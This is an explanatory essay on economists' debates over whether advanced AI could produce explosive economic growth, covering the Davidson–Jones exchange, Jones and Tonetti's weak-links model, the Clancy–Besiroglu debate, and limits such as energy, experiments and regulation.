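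Davidson more convincingly suggested that AI systems could become world-class doctors, lawyers, teachers and engineers without anyone building anything new except computers. Licensed professionals could sign off on their work. AI could also guide a plumber through a repair in real time or direct robots on a building site. This answer to the claim that AI would be limited to office work depends on versatile robots becoming available.

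Jones replied that once AI provided unlimited legal advice, the price of legal advice would collapse and it would hardly count toward GDP. Davidson thought output could grow a lot before that happened, because top-quality expertise is so scarce, but Jones saw no reason the price would take time to fall after supply increased.

#### Half of all tasks

Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of the economy's tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. Both said they used the usual value for how well tasks substitute for one another.

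If workers stay in their current tasks, Davidson's figure implies an elasticity of two thirds and Jones's implies one of about 0.37. If workers moved from the automated tasks to the other half, output would triple at Jones's elasticity and rise eightfold at Davidson's. At 30% growth a year, tripling takes just over four years and an eightfold rise takes about eight. So on either estimate, automating half of all tasks could produce only a short burst of explosive growth.

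Davidson accepted that growth would eventually slow if AI stayed limited to such services, but he asked whether a rapidly growing number of AI systems could move on to other things people value, such as much longer lives. Jones said that a limited period of 30% growth, perhaps a decade, seemed more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, which would make people 250 billion times richer after 100 years. Davidson's definition of explosive growth doesn't require it to last, so their views were closer than their opening positions suggest.

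### Weak links

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since given the argument its most detailed form in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They call tasks "weak links" because the worst-performing ones limit the whole economy, as the weakest link limits a chain.

They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Studies of how easily machines replace people across the whole economy mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These economy-wide values should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because firms also respond to expensive labor by automating more tasks. Davidson's two thirds is therefore near the top of the plausible range.

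Computers provide further evidence. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing power were a good substitute for other inputs, its owners should earn a growing share of income. Their share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%.

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much GDP would rise if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of today's costs. Their answer is:

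GDP multiplier = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so making it free would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity (σ) is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Cognitive work makes up perhaps a third of the economy, and automating all of it would raise GDP by 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 (the published figure is 18%).

This calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing elsewhere. If cognitive work is half of all labor and those people could do the remaining jobs equally well, the labor available for those jobs would double and GDP would rise by about 48%. If the amount of machinery also doubled, GDP would rise by about 140%. Office workers can't instantly become electricians, so the original estimate may be a fair guide to the first few years, but it's too low as a long-run limit.

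Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) attributes the 19% figure to Charles Jones but describes it as the effect of replacing 50% of all economic inputs. At an elasticity of 0.3, making half of all inputs free would raise output by about 35%.

#### From the past to the future

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines in the American private sector have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But most of the benefit came from using machines for more kinds of work. They estimate that if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth from then until 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with the same improvements in machines.

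That finding supports part of the optimists' case, since AI might automate new tasks much faster than engineers have. To test this, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation leads to more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. One simulation uses the history of the whole private sector, and the other assumes that every industry improves like the computer industry.

| | Economy follows past patterns | Every industry improves like computers |
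|---|---|---|
| Initial growth | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | About 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback (above 1 means explosive growth) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| What eventually happens | Growth rises very slowly toward 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

The last row assumes that the share of tasks people do shrinks toward zero. If 3% of tasks could never be automated, growth in both versions would eventually fall back to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

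The cautious version therefore still leads to very fast growth, though not in this century. In that version, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be under constant growth. The version's feedback strength of 0.95 is just below the threshold of 1, so small changes to the inputs could push it over.

The strength of the feedback depends largely on how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. In 2024, Benjamin Jones and X. Liu inferred that rate indirectly from industry data. Charles Jones and Tonetti instead had ChatGPT list important tasks in each industry and judge when businesses automated them. It estimated that the private sector automates about 1.7% of its remaining tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the strength of the feedback would fall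 below 0.6 under Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula. They call their paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

Critics have mostly disputed the assumed speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider possible. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists treating weak links as serious constraints. These points are separate, since someone could accept an elasticity of 0.3 and still expect explosive growth soon if they thought AI would soon take over nearly all tasks.

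In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but might speed up the dangers. AI has to improve almost every part of the economy to accelerate growth, while someone could misuse it to do great harm by attacking a single part, such as the financial system.

### The Clancy–Besiroglu debate

In *The Great Inflection*, a written debate that *Asterisk* magazine published in June 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu discussed whether AI that could do most or all of the work people do would bring explosive growth. Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, gave a 10–20% chance that it would, and Besiroglu gave 65%. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting for at least a decade. Both took that to mean about 20% a year, which is lower than Davidson's 30% threshold, but Davidson didn't require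 the growth to last.

Clancy began with a research model based on one by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Inventing something takes many steps, all of them necessary. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so each step needs 1% more work every year. Suppose also that machines take over 1% of the steps each year. The people freed from those steps do the extra work on the others, and growth stays at 2%. In this model, growth only explodes if automation becomes much faster or reaches every step.

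Besiroglu replied that he thought hard-to-automate tasks would prevent explosive growth only if AI couldn't do about a quarter of all tasks or more. If AI could do 75%, he estimated, having ten times as many digital workers would have at least the same effect as doubling the human workforce, and it is easy to make more chips. The task model gives roughly similar results. Ten times as much output on 75% of tasks would triple total output at an elasticity of 0.5 and raise it by 80% at 0.3, even if nobody changed jobs.

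#### Would investors remove the bottlenecks?

As knowledge work becomes cheap, the tasks AI can't do become relatively expensive, so investors have a strong reason to automate them next. Besiroglu expected research to concentrate on those tasks and, as in his review with Erdil, expected growth to jump when the last of them were automated.

Clancy agreed about the incentive but pointed out that it has always existed. Wages rose throughout the twentieth century, research spending grew enormously, and machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year.

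Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a narrow piece of work and needed expensive changes to everything around them, while a general AI might take over many tasks at once. Engineers also had to design each of the earlier machines. Developers can make AI more capable partly by buying more computation, so progress on automation can grow along with investment. He said the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade, a 100-million-fold increase. (Doubling every six months gives about a millionfold.)

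Clancy noted that none of this computation had sped up growth so far. That is evidence against the view that computation alone would speed up growth, but it is weak evidence about AI that can do people's jobs, because AI could do few of them in that decade. His historical argument is stronger. Optimists have to explain why AI will differ from electricity and computers, and Besiroglu's explanation depends on AI being truly general.

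Other economists were blunter than Clancy. Vollrath (2023), who had commented on Davidson's report, asked on the *Economic Growth Blog* whether AI would cause explosive growth and answered "No" in the subtitle. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called both Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review useful thought experiments with limited methods. Clancy similarly worried about using growth models to forecast a world so unlike the one economists designed them to explain.

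At the end of the debate, Besiroglu said that any probability from 25% to 75% balanced the conflicting evidence, a range that includes the even odds he and Ege Erdil gave in their 2023 review. By 2025, according to the notes for Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, both were "convinced" that explosive growth would happen, but they didn't expect general AI until 2045 or later.

### Physical and social delays

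Clancy thought that even if AI could do every job, other limits would together hold growth down, though he didn't claim that any one of them could stop explosive growth. He expected materials to limit some industries, and time, data or regulation to limit others. Industries without such limits might grow very quickly, but their products would become cheap and make up only a small share of the economy.

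#### Energy and materials

Aghion and colleagues compare computers with power plants. Computers are about 100 billion times as fast as they were in the 1940s, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, partly because Carnot's theorem limits how much work any engine can get from heat.

The weak-links formula applies to scarce resources just as it does to scarce kinds of work. Suppose energy accounts for 5% of costs, its supply is fixed, and AI makes everything else unlimited. Output could then rise about 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold if it is 0.3. If the energy supply also grew tenfold, both limits would be ten times higher, so the dispute is largely about how quickly an economy with advanced AI could build power plants and mines.

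Besiroglu argued that a resource would be a serious obstacle only if the economy depended on it, even advanced technology couldn't replace it, and its supply couldn't be increased roughly tenfold. He saw no evidence that rare earth metals, Clancy's example, met all three conditions. The conditions are sensible, but they test whether a resource limits the eventual size of the economy. Growth of 30% a year also requires the supply to increase quickly, and a mine may take years to open even when the ore is plentiful.

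More machines don't always help either. Benjamin Jones pointed out that self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Making travel much more productive requires inventing a faster way to travel. The same is true of mending a broken bone or enjoying a restaurant meal.

#### Experiments and inventions

Research takes time as well as thought. Clancy's examples were diseases that take years to progress, social programs whose results appear slowly, and rockets that engineers have to build and blow up. Benjamin Jones added that any set of facts fits an infinite number of theories, so researchers need new facts to choose between them. If an AI physicist asked for a bigger particle collider, the results would take years.

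Besiroglu suggested launching tens or hundreds of different rockets at about the same time instead of testing one design each year. This would waste a lot of money, but a society that was short of experimental results and rich in everything else could afford it. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some with simulations. This seems likely to work well for rockets and chips, where the physics is well understood. These methods would help less with a drug whose side effects appear only after five years, because testing it on more patients wouldn't shorten the wait.

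Aghion and colleagues raise two further problems. First, AI might search for ideas much better than people do, but it can't add good ideas to a field that has few left. Second, if each new product replaces the last one almost immediately, inventors earn little from their work, and the human part of research may stop. A government could respond by paying for research directly, so the second problem looks more like a policy problem than a fixed limit.

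#### Law, politics and taste

American law often requires car buyers to go through a dealer, builders to get planning permission, and drug companies to run clinical trials. Doctors, accountants and plumbers need licenses. Clancy expected governments to change such rules, but slowly, through democratic politics. He also expected people to keep preferring live concerts and human judges. Some of the work AI did well would cancel out, as when two rival companies use it to advertise against each other.

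Besiroglu doubted that governments could hold AI back, because the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, training would be roughly 10,000 times cheaper after a decade, and controls would require extraordinary surveillance. Davidson replied to Benjamin Jones that if just one region let AI and robots run its economy, that region would grow explosively, and other places would either copy it or become a shrinking part of the world economy.

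Cheap training makes AI hard to ban, but licensing rules could still keep it out of jobs such as surgery. Davidson's argument about competition between countries is better, since such competition has often overcome domestic resistance. But it requires one region to contain or import everything the new economy needs, including chips, and Davidson agreed that politics could cause significant delays. Conversable Economist also treats organizational and political change as limiting factors, and expects AI's effects on growth to take a few decades, not a year or two.

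### Looking for early signs

If explosive growth is coming, economic data may show signs of it beforehand. In his exchange with Benjamin Jones, Davidson cited a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which AI replaces people in producing goods and services but doesn't speed up research. In such a model, growth accelerates if cheap computers substitute easily for people. Computers' share of income grows in that case, but shrinks if they substitute poorly.

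Their share has shrunk so far, as Jones and Tonetti found. The figures come from official data published in 2024, so they predate much of the recent surge in AI investment. If that share rose even as chip prices fell, that would be strong evidence against the weak-links view.

Other measures in Jones and Tonetti give a mixed picture:

- Capital's share of American private-sector income was 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. It would approach 100% if machines took over everything.
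- The overall rate of automation has slowed slightly since 2000, but in the software industry it has increased substantially.
- Productivity in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017. Productivity in the private sector as a whole grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

The last comparison is relevant to an objection Davidson lists in his report, that no part of the economy has yet grown explosively. The computer industry has come closest, but its progress didn't make the whole economy accelerate.

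Forecasts for the next decade are modest. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years. He estimates that it will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over a decade, 0.7 points a year would add about 7% to output, while growth of 30% a year would multiply output by 14.

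Acemoglu's figure only partly counters Davidson's argument, which concerns AI that can replace most workers. Both could be right if such AI is more than ten years away. Clancy and Besiroglu cite a survey of economists from around 2023 in which 20% thought that AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 61% were uncertain.

### What would change their minds

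Clancy said that either much faster automation or full automation would break with history. To persuade him, AI would have to take over tasks far faster than machines have in the past, including physical tasks and the slow parts of research. Quickly automating programming alone wouldn't be enough, since Jones and Tonetti calculate that even free software would add only about 2% to GDP.

The strongest evidence against explosive growth would be highly capable AI that had little economic effect. If AI could do three quarters of people's tasks, companies spent heavily on automating the rest, and growth still stayed near 2% for 20 or 30 years, Besiroglu's argument would have failed, because he expected the shift from little automation to extensive automation to take only decades. Good estimates of an elasticity well below 0.3 would also weaken the case for explosive growth, although they would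 matter less if AI could do everything.

Interest rates might give an earlier signal. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so a widespread belief in explosive growth should push interest rates up. Higher rates would only show what investors expect, and investors could be wrong.

GDP may be a poor early test of whether full automation is coming. When Jones and Tonetti assume that past patterns continue, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or can never do the last 3%, even though the two futures are very different in the long run.
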